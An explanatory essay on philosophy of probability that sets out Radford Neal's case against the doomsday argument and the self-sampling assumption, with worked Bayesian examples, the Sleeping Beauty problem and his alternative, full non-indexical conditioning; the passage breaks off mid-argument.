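# Radford Neal's Rejection of the Doomsday Argument and the Self-Sampling Assumption

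## The doomsday argument and the self-sampling assumption

The doomsday argument uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. It starts from your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, which is about 60 billion for someone alive today. That rank is extraordinarily early if humanity spreads through the galaxy and hundreds of trillions of people live, but somewhere in the middle if humanity dies out within a few centuries. Defenders of the argument count your birth rank as evidence for the shorter future, and hold that you should therefore raise whatever risk of extinction you had worked out from asteroids, wars and diseases.

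Radford Neal, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of Toronto from 1995 to 2016, rejects both the conclusion of the doomsday argument and the assumption beneath it, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. He does so in a technical report, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The dispute continues. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman defend the step that Neal attacks and name him as a forceful opponent of it.

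### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The argument applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the rule with two urns in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. A man picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. He then has to judge which urn he picked.

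Before the draw, each urn had a probability of 1/2, called the prior. The likelihood, or chance of drawing number 7, is 1/10 for the ten-ball urn and 1/1,000,000 for the large one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the two products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence, which is 99.999 per cent for the ten-ball urn. The calculation is quicker in odds, the ratio of one probability to the other. The odds began at 1 to 1 and the likelihoods differ by a factor of 100,000, so the odds end at 100,000 to 1 in favor of the ten-ball urn.

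The doomsday argument is roughly the same reasoning, with the total number of humans in place of the number of balls and your birth rank in place of the number 7. The comparison is awkward because nobody drew you the way somebody drew the ball.

### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of it, published it in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. Carter's own short statement of it comes from a talk, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004). He reasons that comparable individuals within a civilisation deserve comparable prior weight, so you are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in its history. The people born after you are therefore unlikely to greatly outnumber those born before you.

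The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently arrived at a different version of the argument, which he published in 1993. If nothing is special about the moment at which you observe a thing, that moment falls at random between the thing's beginning and its end, and you can be 95 per cent confident that the thing will last for a further 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Gott applied this reasoning to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. For a species with 60 billion births behind it, the rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births to come.

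Bostrom objects that Gott ignores the prior. If you belong to a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you would be foolish to predict the monument's future from its age. Neal sets Gott aside more briefly, because he thinks versions like this one depend on an unsupported intuition that being so early would be surprising. He deals only with Leslie's version, which includes the prior and can be stated formally if one assumption is granted.

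### Treating yourself as a sample

Bostrom named that assumption the self-sampling assumption, or SSA: you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set from which you treat yourself as drawn, such as all humans who ever live, or all intelligent beings anywhere. (Neal's main complaint is that nothing in the world settles which set to use. Take it to be all humans for now.)

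No one who uses SSA believes in an actual lottery. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) jokingly disown the idea of a time-travelling stork. They treat SSA as a rule for setting the conditional probability that you are a particular observer, given what the world contains. Which observer you are is indexical information, meaning information about which person, place or time in the world is yours. "I am roughly the 60 billionth human" is indexical, but "At least 60 billion humans have been born" is not, because an alien historian could know it as well as you do.

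Leslie gives a good example in support of this reasoning, which Bostrom quotes in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999). An experimenter plans to rear three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but you don't know which sex makes up the larger batch. You should bet that it is the female one, because if everyone in the experiment bets on their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose. You shouldn't refuse to bet on the ground that your genes were always going to make you female, since people who do so give up an almost certain win.

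The case is persuasive, and it does treat people from different centuries as one pool. But the experiment contains 5,003 people however the plan turns out. In the doomsday argument the number of people is uncertain, so another principle can apply. Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to how many there are. Accepting both SIA and SSA removes the doomsday shift, because their effects cancel. The argument therefore requires accepting SSA and denying SIA, a position Neal writes as SSA–SIA and one can call SSA alone.

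### The shift, step by step

Neal sets out the derivation as follows. Let N be the unknown total number of humans who will ever be born, and R your birth rank. Under SSA, if the total is n, you are equally likely to be any one of the n. So

P(R = r | N = n) = 1/n if n ≥ r, and 0 if n < r.

To get the posterior, multiply the prior for each total by this likelihood and rescale. For every n that is at least r,

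P(N = n | R = r) = (P(N = n) / n) ÷ (the sum of P(N = m) / m over all m ≥ r).

Your birth rank rules out any total number of humans smaller than that rank. Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of each remaining total is proportional to its prior probability divided by the total. If two remaining totals were equally probable beforehand and one is twice the other, the larger becomes half as probable as the smaller.

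Neal's example has only two possible futures. Either we destroy ourselves soon and the total number of humans who ever live is 100 billion, or we colonise the galaxy and it is 100 trillion. Suppose you think, on ordinary evidence, that these futures are equally likely, and your birth rank is 60 billion.

| Total number of humans | Prior | Likelihood of your rank | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
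|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1/2 | 1/10¹¹ | 5×10⁻¹² | 0.999001 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1/2 | 1/10¹⁴ | 5×10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000999 |

The doomsday argument lowers the probability of colonising the galaxy from one half to about one in a thousand. The drop is larger if the future population is larger. If our descendants settle 10¹⁰ stars with 10¹⁰ people around each, the total is at least 10²⁰, and the odds against that future increase by a factor of a billion.

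The rank of 6×10¹⁰ matters in the table only because it is low enough for both totals to be possible. Any rank up to 10¹¹ would give the same posterior, which is useful because estimates of the rank vary. Bostrom and Ćirković use 70 billion, and more recent estimates are nearer 100 billion, according to a forum post titled *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*.

Compare what happens if you learn only that N is at least r, that is, that humanity has got as far as its 60 billionth birth. The posterior is then

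P(N = n | N ≥ r) = P(N = n) ÷ (the sum of P(N = m) over all m ≥ r),

with no division by n. Both of Neal's futures contain a 60 billionth human, so the news was certain on either hypothesis and favours neither. The probability of colonising the galaxy stays at one half. The whole thousandfold shift comes from the indexical remainder, the fact that the 60 billionth human is you, together with the rule that SSA supplies for weighing that fact.

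### A revised prior is not a date

The argument raises the probability that doom is near, but whether doom becomes likely also depends on the prior. With two hypotheses about the total number of humans, the shift multiplies the odds on the smaller total by the ratio of the larger to the smaller. Bostrom uses totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, with a prior of 5 per cent for the smaller, and your birth rank raises that to about 98 per cent. If the prior were one in a million, the same factor of a thousand would raise it only to about one in a thousand, and you could still plan for the long run. Brewer and colleagues, who accept the division by n, similarly describe it as a fairly modest factor that a strong prior can withstand.

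Leslie is not a fatalist. In a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (1996), he describes raising his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent. This multiplies the odds by about thirteen, far less than a thousand. The shift may be this small partly because he believes the argument loses much of its force if the future is not yet determined, though Bostrom thinks Leslie need not concede this. Bostrom also reports that Leslie gives humanity a 70 per cent chance of colonising the galaxy, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 per cent risk of extinction.

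How long a given number of future births would take depends on the size of the population. In Neal's smaller future, about 40 billion people are still to be born. If 12 billion people are alive at a time and each lives 80 years, there are 150 million births a year, and the 40 billion births take about 270 years. With a population of 100 million, they would take 32,000 years. Carter accordingly allows for two outcomes, a catastrophe fairly soon or a gradual decline in population that begins earlier and lasts longer. Bostrom adds that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class, in which case there could be few future "humans" without extinction.

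### How much depends on having two hypotheses

Neal's example uses two totals for simplicity, as most presentations do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2024), in *Reasoning about doom*, thinks this simplification accounts for much of the alarm. He starts with the same two totals, 100 billion and 100 trillion at even odds, and gets the same 99.9 per cent probability of early doom. He then spreads the prior evenly over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. Conditioning on birth rank makes the probability of a total k proportional to 1/k. Any particular small total is still far more probable than any particular large one, but there are vastly more large ones. For example, the total 10¹¹ is about as probable as the thousand or so totals just above 10¹⁴ combined.

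With Schwarz's birth rank of 50 billion, the chance that more than 100 trillion humans will ever live is about 96 per cent, and the chance that more than half of all humans have already been born is about one in 300.

But that calculation started from an absurdly optimistic prior. Under the even spread, the chance of a total below 100 trillion was about 10⁻⁸⁶, and dividing by n raised it to nearly 4 per cent, so the shift toward smaller totals is as large as ever. Bostrom had made this reply years before to Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who argued that considering more hypotheses could push doomsday back. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he writes that if this worked, anyone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have calmed down by the same method. In Korb and Oliver's own example, with totals up to about two trillion,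 taking birth rank into account still cuts the expected number of humans from about a trillion to 562 billion.

Schwarz does not recommend the even spread either. He points out that we know a great deal besides our birth rank, including that the population has been growing and cannot grow for ever, and that it is hard to say how to combine all this. He therefore offers a simpler case, in which we have built a device that will kill everyone if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee our survival among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Here there are just two hypotheses, and even odds are reasonable. Anyone who applies SSA alone must conclude from an early birth rank that the digit is almost certainly even. Schwarz calls this seemingly unreasonable. Since objecting to the prior does not avoid the conclusion, anyone who wants to resist it has to challenge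 the 1/n likelihood.

### Where Bostrom stands

Readers often assume that Bostrom accepts the doomsday argument, because he derives it from SSA and has argued at length against attempts to refute it. He estimates that he has encountered over a hundred such attempts. One objection is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees, but replies that if all humans guessed that they were not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, nine in ten would be right. Another objection is that we know far more about ourselves than our birth rank. The reply is that a ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random ball after someone examines it under a microscope and learns more about it. In *The doomsday argument* (2008), a short piece for general readers, Bostrom still maintains that nobody has found a simple or trivial flaw.

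Yet he also writes, "I think DA ultimately fails". His doubt concerns where the likelihoods come from. You can ask the man with the urn what chance he would have given to number 7 before he looked at the ball. To ask a doomsday sceptic the same kind of question, you would have to describe a situation in which the sceptic knows everything relevant about wars and asteroids but not their own birth rank. Bostrom tries to construct one from uncertainty about alien species, but finds that it does not work, because the sceptic knows all along that they are about the 60 billionth *human*. Until someone describes such a situation, the sceptic may decline to assign the 1/n probabilities.

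Bostrom's own theory, first developed in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), allows a thinker's reference class to change from one moment to another, so SSA in its simple form is correct only in special cases. On that basis, he and Ćirković call the doomsday argument inconclusive, which they say depends on assumptions about indexical probabilities that one can, and arguably should, reject. They also reject SIA. Neal goes further and considers the doomsday argument absurd. He sees the freedom Bostrom allows in choosing a reference class as a large part of what is wrong with it.

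## Neal's case against reference classes

Neal's main objection to the doomsday argument has three premises. The size of the doomsday shift depends on which observers you put in your reference class. Your choice of class expresses an ethical judgement about who counts, if it expresses anything at all. And an ethical judgement shouldn't change what you believe about matters of fact, such as whether our descendants will colonise the galaxy. Since you can't apply SSA alone without choosing a class, Neal concludes that you shouldn't use it to predict extinction.

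### How the prediction changes with the class

In the earlier example of two futures, one with 100 billion humans and the other with 100 trillion, the shift is the ratio of the totals, which is 1,000. If the reference class also includes extinct species of the genus *Homo*, or the other great apes, and this adds 900 billion past individuals to both totals, the ratio falls to about 100. The odds of colonising the galaxy are then about 1/100 instead of 1/1000. Neal thinks choices of this kind could easily change the result tenfold. If apes belong in the class only when they are clever enough, research into whether apes can learn language would also affect our estimate of the odds of reaching other stars.

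Neal's archaeological case keeps the reference class fixed. Suppose archaeologists discover that 100 billion more people than we thought lived in China between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. Your birth rank rises from 60 billion to 160 billion and the smaller total from 100 billion to 200 billion, while the larger total hardly changes. The odds of colonising the galaxy improve from 1/1000 to 1/500. Neal asks whether Chinese archaeology should affect your beliefs like this. But the number of past humans is a plain fact, and anyone who accepts SSA has a reason to care about it, because the more people came before you, the less unusual your position in a long history would be. A defender can therefore accept the result, which makes the doomsday argument look odd but not arbitrary.

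The case of brain implants does depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose our descendants will settle the galaxy only after they have begun implanting computers in their brains. If you exclude people with implants from your class as not human, both futures contain about the same number of its members and the shift disappears. Including them restores the shift in full. Leslie replies that the choice matters little, because the next few centuries would be full of people whom anyone would call human, and the argument can at least warn us about those centuries. He thinks human thought is unlikely to be transferred to machines in that time. Bostrom objects in *The Doomsday Argument* that many people in the field expect machines with human-level thought much sooner. A defender can also use Bostrom's point that a reference class can end without extinction, in which case the "doom" might consist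 of everyone getting an implant.

Neal's boldest case replaces individuals with intellectual communities. People have discussed the doomsday argument at length, so the relevant unit may be the community of thinkers. There used to be many such communities, but modern communications have left only one. If civilisation collapsed without extinction, there would be many again, whereas a civilisation able to settle the galaxy would probably stay in touch and so remain a single community. If a thousand communities have existed so far and a collapse would lead to a thousand more, SSA doubles the odds of colonising the galaxy.

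A defender of SSA can fairly reply that beliefs belong to people and that SSA is a rule for a person wondering which person they are. This reply is harder for Bostrom to make, because he later changed the unit from whole observers to short stretches of their lives.

Leslie thinks you can freely pick the class to suit your question, much as you might decide which shades count as red before estimating how many red balls an urn contains. Bostrom shows why this fails with an example in which humanity will die out at the same moment as the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. On ordinary evidence, you put the probability that this happens before 2100 at 25 per cent. Nobody knew of the discovery before 1953, so a long future would make you a far earlier member of the DNA-knowing class than of the human one. The shift towards doom would therefore be larger with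 the DNA-knowing class, and you would get two answers to the same question. Bostrom thus grants Neal's premise that the prediction depends on the class.

Neal argues that the decision you face doesn't settle which reference class to use. Suppose you are deciding whether to have another child, given that the Earth may soon be destroyed, and your class is everyone who could make that choice. Neal objects that organisms have been able to have another child for hundreds of millions of years. Any line you draw among them will be vague, and the resulting probabilities could vary by a factor of ten or more depending on where you draw it. He adds that standard probability theory already solves the everyday problems that seem to need a reference class, provided you use all your evidence.

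### Is choosing a class like choosing a prior?

Bostrom accepts that the choice of reference class is probably partly subjective. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he compares it to choosing a Bayesian prior. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can start from different priors about what the world contains, and Bostrom sees no reason why such people's indexical beliefs should not differ too.

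Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a reference class does not. Two people with different priors for an asteroid strike disagree about asteroids, and an astronomer could help them. But two people who agree about asteroids, wars and rockets could still give odds of extinction that differ tenfold because only one of them includes apes in the reference class, and astronomical evidence would not settle their disagreement.

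I think Neal's "ethical" is the wrong word, but the answer works without it.

Bostrom sorts observers by how similar their states of mind and their information are, not by moral worth, so someone could care a great deal about chimpanzees and still leave them out of the class. But a judgement of similarity is no more evidence about the future than an ethical judgement would be.

Even if a defender argued that the simplest class is the right one, a class of all observations would leave open whether apes make any. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* combines this class with a simple model in which the population grows exponentially, peaks briefly and collapses. Our position in history is typical under that combination, but the model assumes the collapse from the start.

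Bostrom's own theory uses observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's life, and this lets a thinker change reference classes. He illustrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror.

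Suppose you see that your beard is black. If your reference class contains all observer-moments, counting one per person per hour, then moments of knowing that one's beard is black make up half the class on tails but only a quarter on heads. Your probability of heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The doomsday argument reasons the same way, with future generations in place of the white-bearded man. If the moments of knowing that one's beard is black form their own reference class, the probability stays at 1/2.

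Bostrom limits this freedom by rejecting a reference class that contains only moments indistinguishable from your own, because it would prevent you from learning from evidence. Suppose that under one theory, two of three rooms hold black-bearded people, and under a rival theory only one does. If your beard is black, you should favour the first theory by two to one, but the narrow class leaves you at even odds.

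Bostrom leaves open the choice between this class and a class of everyone. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, he treats an argument as more rigorous the less it depends on that choice. The doomsday argument does badly by this standard because it requires people of the far future to share a class with you. Those people may have very different concerns and even different kinds of brain, and he thinks nobody is obliged to include them. Bostrom and Neal therefore agree that the argument should not compel anyone. They disagree about someone who does include the far future and so expects extinction. Bostrom has no decisive objection to this person's reasoning, but Neal thinks the person has let a definition change their forecast.

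### The same reasoning in other places

Neal also applies the doomsday reasoning to cases where he expects few people to accept it. Suppose you detect an asteroid that will certainly kill everyone. You are alone on the remote island of South Georgia, and the asteroid will strike the opposite side of the Earth, so you know you will be the last human to die. Under SSA, being last is less probable if many people have lived than if few have. You should therefore start to take seriously the idea that the population statistics were faked and the history books are wrong. If you had given one chance in a million to a hoax in which only 60,000 people ever lived, rather than the usual estimate of 60 billion, you should now consider the two equally likely.

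A defender can reply that a hoax deserves a far lower prior because the evidence for recorded history is so strong. That may preserve our belief in recorded history, but the argument still shifts probability in the wrong direction. Leslie also cannot appeal to his view that the argument weakens when the future is undetermined, because the past is already settled.

In another case, you live in a village of about 100 people in the Himalayas. Visitors tell you it is the highest permanent settlement in the world, and from their reports you think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. If you rank everyone by altitude, you are in the top hundred or so. Under SSA, such a rank is a thousand times less probable in the larger population, so it would make you almost certain, wrongly, that the world contains only a few million people.

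SSA produces the same shift for any group of known size to which you know you belong, so Neal's objection does not depend on choosing a scale on which the villagers are extreme. His example is the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing. If you knew that you were one of them but had no idea of your birth rank, you would still have to shift your beliefs towards a smaller total for humanity. Perhaps a defender could exclude groups that are too closely tied to you, such as the speakers of a dying language whose last speaker is you. But it would be hard to do this without also excluding the group the doomsday argument uses, everyone born no later than you.

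Neal's Jupiter case needs no ranking. In it, you are convinced that only our solar system has planets and that at most 10¹² humans will ever live. You think Jupiter may have intelligent inhabitants, who would number 10¹⁶ if they exist. When your reference class includes all intelligent observers, your chance of being human is about 1/10,000 if they exist and 1 if they don't. By this reasoning, you should cut the odds that they exist by a factor of 10,000 without observing Jupiter.

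Lacki (2021) points out in *The Noonday Argument* that a defender could count this as a success, because Jupiter really is uninhabited and astronomers of past centuries thought otherwise. But the same reasoning counts against intelligent life everywhere else. It also counts against consciousness in other animals, even though we have some evidence that other animals are conscious.

Lacki himself argues that SSA leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you give solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If 100 billion people have really lived, SSA gives you at most one chance in 100 billion of being the particular person you are. If you are the only one, that probability is 1, because you could not have been anyone else. The odds therefore rise to about 100 to 1 in favour of solipsism. The argument works with almost any reference class, which makes it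 unusually rigorous by Bostrom's standard.

Lacki describes how SSA can avoid leading to solipsism. A lone mind could have imagined being any of those 100 billion people, so once you specify what it imagines, solipsism no longer predicts your experiences better than the ordinary view does. But Lacki argues that if you specify the hypotheses about humanity's future in the same detail, the doomsday argument fails too.

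Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, denies that there is any reference class to choose, because nobody can identify other people's first-person experiences and count the ones that match their own. If we instead describe observers from the outside, as physical systems, they lose their special role and we could just as well reason about ants. Burock lists Neal among those who treat the reference class as a technical issue, but that description doesn't fit Neal well, since he wants to abolish it. Burock's objection is stronger against arguments about observer-moments than against Leslie's argument, which needs only a count of human births.

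### Beauty and the Prince

Neal also tests this kind of reasoning by imagining a companion observer, an intelligent friend who has the same information as you, and asking whether your principles would lead you both to the same conclusion. If they wouldn't, he thinks you should question how you reached yours.

He applies the test to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, not knowing the day, what probability should she give to heads? The philosopher David Lewis answered 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake and has learned nothing new. Adam Elga answered 1/3. One argument for 1/3 is that if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, about a third of her wakings would follow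 heads.

SSA alone gives heads a probability of 1/2 if Beauty's reference class contains only her own wakings. Neal adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, and they erase his memory of Monday too. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. Beauty will still say 1/2 and the Prince 1/3, however long they discuss it. Beauty could work out the Prince's answer even if he were behind a curtain, and Neal doubts that it would matter if the Prince were not there at all.

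Beauty and the Prince can agree if they use the same reference class. If the class contains both people's wakings, there are three on heads, one of them Beauty's, and four on tails, two of them hers. The chance that a waking in the class is Beauty's is therefore 1/3 on heads and 2/4 on tails, which gives her a probability of 2/5 for heads. The Prince starts at 4/7 and lowers his probability to 2/5 when he sees her. If the class contains all wakings by all humans, both arrive at about 1/3.

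| Wakings in the class | Beauty's probability of heads | Prince's, before he sees Beauty | Prince's, after he sees her awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty's and the Prince's | 2/5 | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| All human wakings | about 1/3 | about 1/2 | about 1/3 |

The test therefore does not refute SSA, but it requires companions to use a reference class that includes them both. Neal finds the answer of 2/5 doubtful because it depends on the number of companions. A second prince would change it to 3/8.

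Bostrom also gets 1/2, 2/5 and about 1/3, without a Prince. He gets 2/5 by including Beauty's observer-moments before and after the ones in question. He concludes from this variety that the problem is incomplete until you specify who else exists and who belongs in Beauty's reference class. Neal thinks the variety supports 1/3, the answer given by the broad reference class he considers natural.

Lewis's answer, that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2, also implies that with ordinary updating she should raise it to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Neal calls this ridiculous, since she is now in the position of anyone who has slept well and has to predict the toss of a fair coin. Bostrom keeps her at 1/2 throughout by having her change reference class when she learns the day. Neal replies that this relies on the narrow classes that the Prince example rules out.

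A supporter of 1/2 can deny that Beauty and the Prince have the same evidence, because the Prince might have found Beauty asleep, but she could not have found herself asleep. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz holds that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if there are rational norms connecting your beliefs at different times, and that the answer is 1/3 if there are not. With such a norm, Beauty could keep her Sunday opinion while the Prince revised his.

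In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) rejects this kind of defence and argues that waking does give Beauty evidence. Suppose she is dreaming and gives heads a probability of 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, and this lowers the probability she gives heads. Ackermans reaches this result using only principles that Lewis's followers accept, but needs two further assumptions to get exactly 1/3. The dreaming Beauty resembles the Prince because neither can take Beauty's waking for granted.

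Even if Neal is right about Beauty, his test does less damage to Bostrom's way of avoiding the doomsday argument. The test requires people who can compare their conclusions to share a reference class. Nobody alive today can compare conclusions with a colonist born a million years from now, so Bostrom can still leave the colonist out. But he cannot leave out a companion merely for being a different type of observer. Neal points out that this makes SSA hard to apply, because you would have to know everyone with whom you should expect to agree before you could choose your class.

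## Why conditioning on all your memories removes the shift

Neal replaces SSA with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which doesn't require choosing a reference class. Under FNC, you condition on everything you know, down to the most trivial thing you remember, except for indexical information. Your evidence is that someone with all your memories exists, and you leave out the indexical fact that this person is you.

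People usually condition only on the information they think is relevant. To forecast tomorrow's weather, you use the barometer and ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher. Including the name would do no harm, because irrelevant information doesn't change the probabilities. In a puzzle like the doomsday argument, people disagree about what is relevant, so Neal conditions on everything.

### Three coin tosses

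Neal illustrates the rule with a thought experiment. Experimenters recruit you and an unknown number of other people. Based on what you know about budgets in experimental philosophy, you consider every total from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject goes alone into a room, tosses a fair coin three times and writes down the result. You write down heads, tails, tails (HTT). You then want to infer how many subjects there are.

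Suppose you condition only on some subject having recorded HTT. With n subjects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. Rescaling gives a probability of 0.0093 that there is one subject and 0.0690 that there are twenty. Neal thinks this looks wrong, because you had to record some sequence, so which one you recorded shouldn't affect your estimate of the number of subjects. He also thinks the fact that the experimenters recruited you at all should favour a large experiment more strongly than this.

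Indexical reasoning does better. If the experimenters pick n subjects from a pool of M people, the chance that they pick you is n/M, and your chance of tossing HTT is 1/8 whatever n is. The M and the 1/8 drop out when you rescale. Since the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210,

P(N = n | you took part and recorded HTT) = n/210,

which is 0.0048 for one subject and 0.0952 for twenty.

FNC gives the same answer without using the fact that the subject who recorded HTT is you. It uses only the fact that some subject recorded HTT and has your age, hair colour, tastes in music and food, and so on. Let ε be the tiny chance that any given subject has all these traits. The chance that at least one of n subjects has them and also tosses HTT is 1 − (1 − ε/8)ⁿ, which is almost exactly nε/8 when ε is so small. The ε cancels, and the posterior is again n/210.

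The first calculation went wrong because several subjects could easily have recorded HTT, so the chance that somebody did levels off as n grows. A full description of you is practically unique, so it can replace the word "I".

The forum post *Your existence is informative* objects that conditioning on all your memories makes irrelevant detail matter. It seems implausible that seeing that the table is made of blue chipboard should change what you conclude from a measurement. In Neal's experiment, someone who remembered only HTT would consider twenty subjects about seven times as probable as one, while someone with ordinary memories would consider them twenty times as probable. A defender can reply that no real person remembers so little. But FNC gives the ordinary answer only if your memories are detailed enough to be unique, and in a large enough universe they won't be.

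### The doomsday calculation again

Now let N be the total number of humans who will ever live, and suppose your memories include your birth rank r. Let ε be the chance that the person born at rank r has all your other memories. Then

P(someone exists with rank r and your other memories | N = n) = ε if n ≥ r, and 0 if n < r.

In the coin experiment, each extra subject was another chance for someone to fit your description. Here extra people don't add such chances, because only one human has rank r and everyone born later has a higher rank. The likelihood is therefore ε for every total of at least r, and it cancels. The posterior is the prior with totals below r ruled out and the rest rescaled, just as if you had learned only that at least 60 billion humans have been born. In Neal's example, the likelihood is ε whether 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans ever live, so the odds on colonising the galaxy stay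 even, whereas SSA alone reduced them to one in a thousand.

Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, restates the point with smaller numbers. If you are the twelfth person ever born, someone with your traits is as likely to be born twelfth in a history of 15 people as in one of 15 million. He adds that the eventual total is related to other facts about nature, which you should condition on separately. Neal likewise puts what you know about asteroids and weapons into the prior. Under FNC, you can still expect an early extinction based on evidence of that kind.

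You also don't need to know your rank exactly. It is enough that none of the additional 99.9 trillion people could have your memories. A colonist born near another star, for example, won't remember your childhood on Earth.

Brewer and colleagues point out that if you had all your other memories but didn't know your rank, you could turn up at any of N places in history, which would favour larger totals in proportion to N. Learning your rank would then make early extinction more probable, but only by cancelling the earlier increase in the probability of a long future. In Neal's example, you would first favour the larger future by 1,000 to 1 and then return to even odds.

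### The older route through SIA

Combining SSA with SIA also leaves the odds even, because their effects cancel. In Neal's example, SIA favours the larger future by a factor of 1,000 and SSA favours the smaller one by the same factor. According to *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Dennis Dieks first raised something like this objection in 1992, Kopf and colleagues showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Ken Olum gave a clear treatment of it in 2002.

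Bostrom replies that this cancellation may be the strongest point in SIA's favor, but that adopting SIA merely to escape the doomsday argument begs the question. FNC is less open to this charge because people already accept that they should use all their evidence, though they don't already accept that they should leave out the indexical part, which the doomsday argument depends on.

Neal shows that SSA and SIA together give the same answer as FNC for any reference class broad enough to include everyone who might have observed what you have, since SIA multiplies by the size of the class and SSA divides by it. FNC's advantage is that it needs no reference class. For example, under SIA you would multiply the odds that all bacteria are intelligent by about 10²¹, because bacteria outnumber humans by that factor. Under SSA you would then reduce the odds again because you turned out to be human.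 Under FNC you do neither, because you are not a bacterium, so whether bacteria are intelligent has no effect on the chance that someone with your memories exists.

### Other intelligent species

Adding other species to the reference class can remove the doomsday shift even under SSA. Bostrom supposes you know that there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, and that humanity is one of them. Most people live in the large civilisations, so under SSA being human makes it a thousand times more likely that humanity is large. Your early rank within humanity then makes it a thousand times less likely, so the two factors cancel.

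But this requires you to know how many civilisations are large. Suppose you know only that there are a million intelligent species, and that either all of them die out after 200 billion births or all of them last for 200 trillion. Under SSA, your chance of being among the first 200 billion of your species is 1 in the first case and 1/1000 in the second. You would therefore conclude that intelligent species, including ours, tend to die out early.

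Neal's rule also blocks this version. Every species that reaches its rth member adds one more chance that someone with rank r has your memories. If all million species reach that point, the probability that such a person exists is about a million times ε, whether the species then die out or fill their galaxies. A theory on which few species reach rank r would lose probability because fewer species reach our stage, regardless of what happens to them afterwards.

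### Whether "this is me" adds anything

FNC resembles the objection that we know far more about ourselves than our birth ranks. Besides the example of the ball under the microscope, Bostrom answers this objection with one about nationality. Suppose Swedes and Americans belong to the same reference class and you don't know which country has more people. Finding that you are a Swede is some evidence that Sweden has more. Learning your employer, your genome and your family tree back seven generations doesn't weaken this evidence, because none of these facts is evidence about either country's size.

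This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a person we know a lot about can't be a random sample, but Neal's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Under FNC, too, being a Swede with your memories favours a larger Sweden, because every additional Swede is another chance for someone to fit your description. The two rules differ over the Americans. Suppose you know there are 10 million Swedes and think there are either 10 million or 290 million Americans. Under SSA, your chance of being a Swede is 1/2 in the first case and 1/30 in the second, so your being a Swede favours the smaller America by 15 to 1. Under FNC, the number of Americans is irrelevant, since none of them could be the Swede with your memories. People born after you are in the same position as the Americans, and further detail about yourself won't settle which rule is correct.

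Whether the doomsday shift disappears depends on whether "this person is me" is evidence beyond your memories. For it to be, Neal says, everyone would need something like a unique "essence" besides their memories, and you would have to know your own. If your essence was bound to exist and might have gone to any of the n humans, the chance that it went to the rth is 1/n, and the shift returns. Neal sees no reason to believe in anything so mystical unless doing without it has implausible results. He adds that if there were essences, a larger population would presumably make yours more likely to exist, which leads back to SIA and cancels the shift.

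Brewer and colleagues try to get the same factor without the mysticism. They multiply the probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that this person, out of all N, is the one selected:

(ε if N ≥ r) × 1/N.

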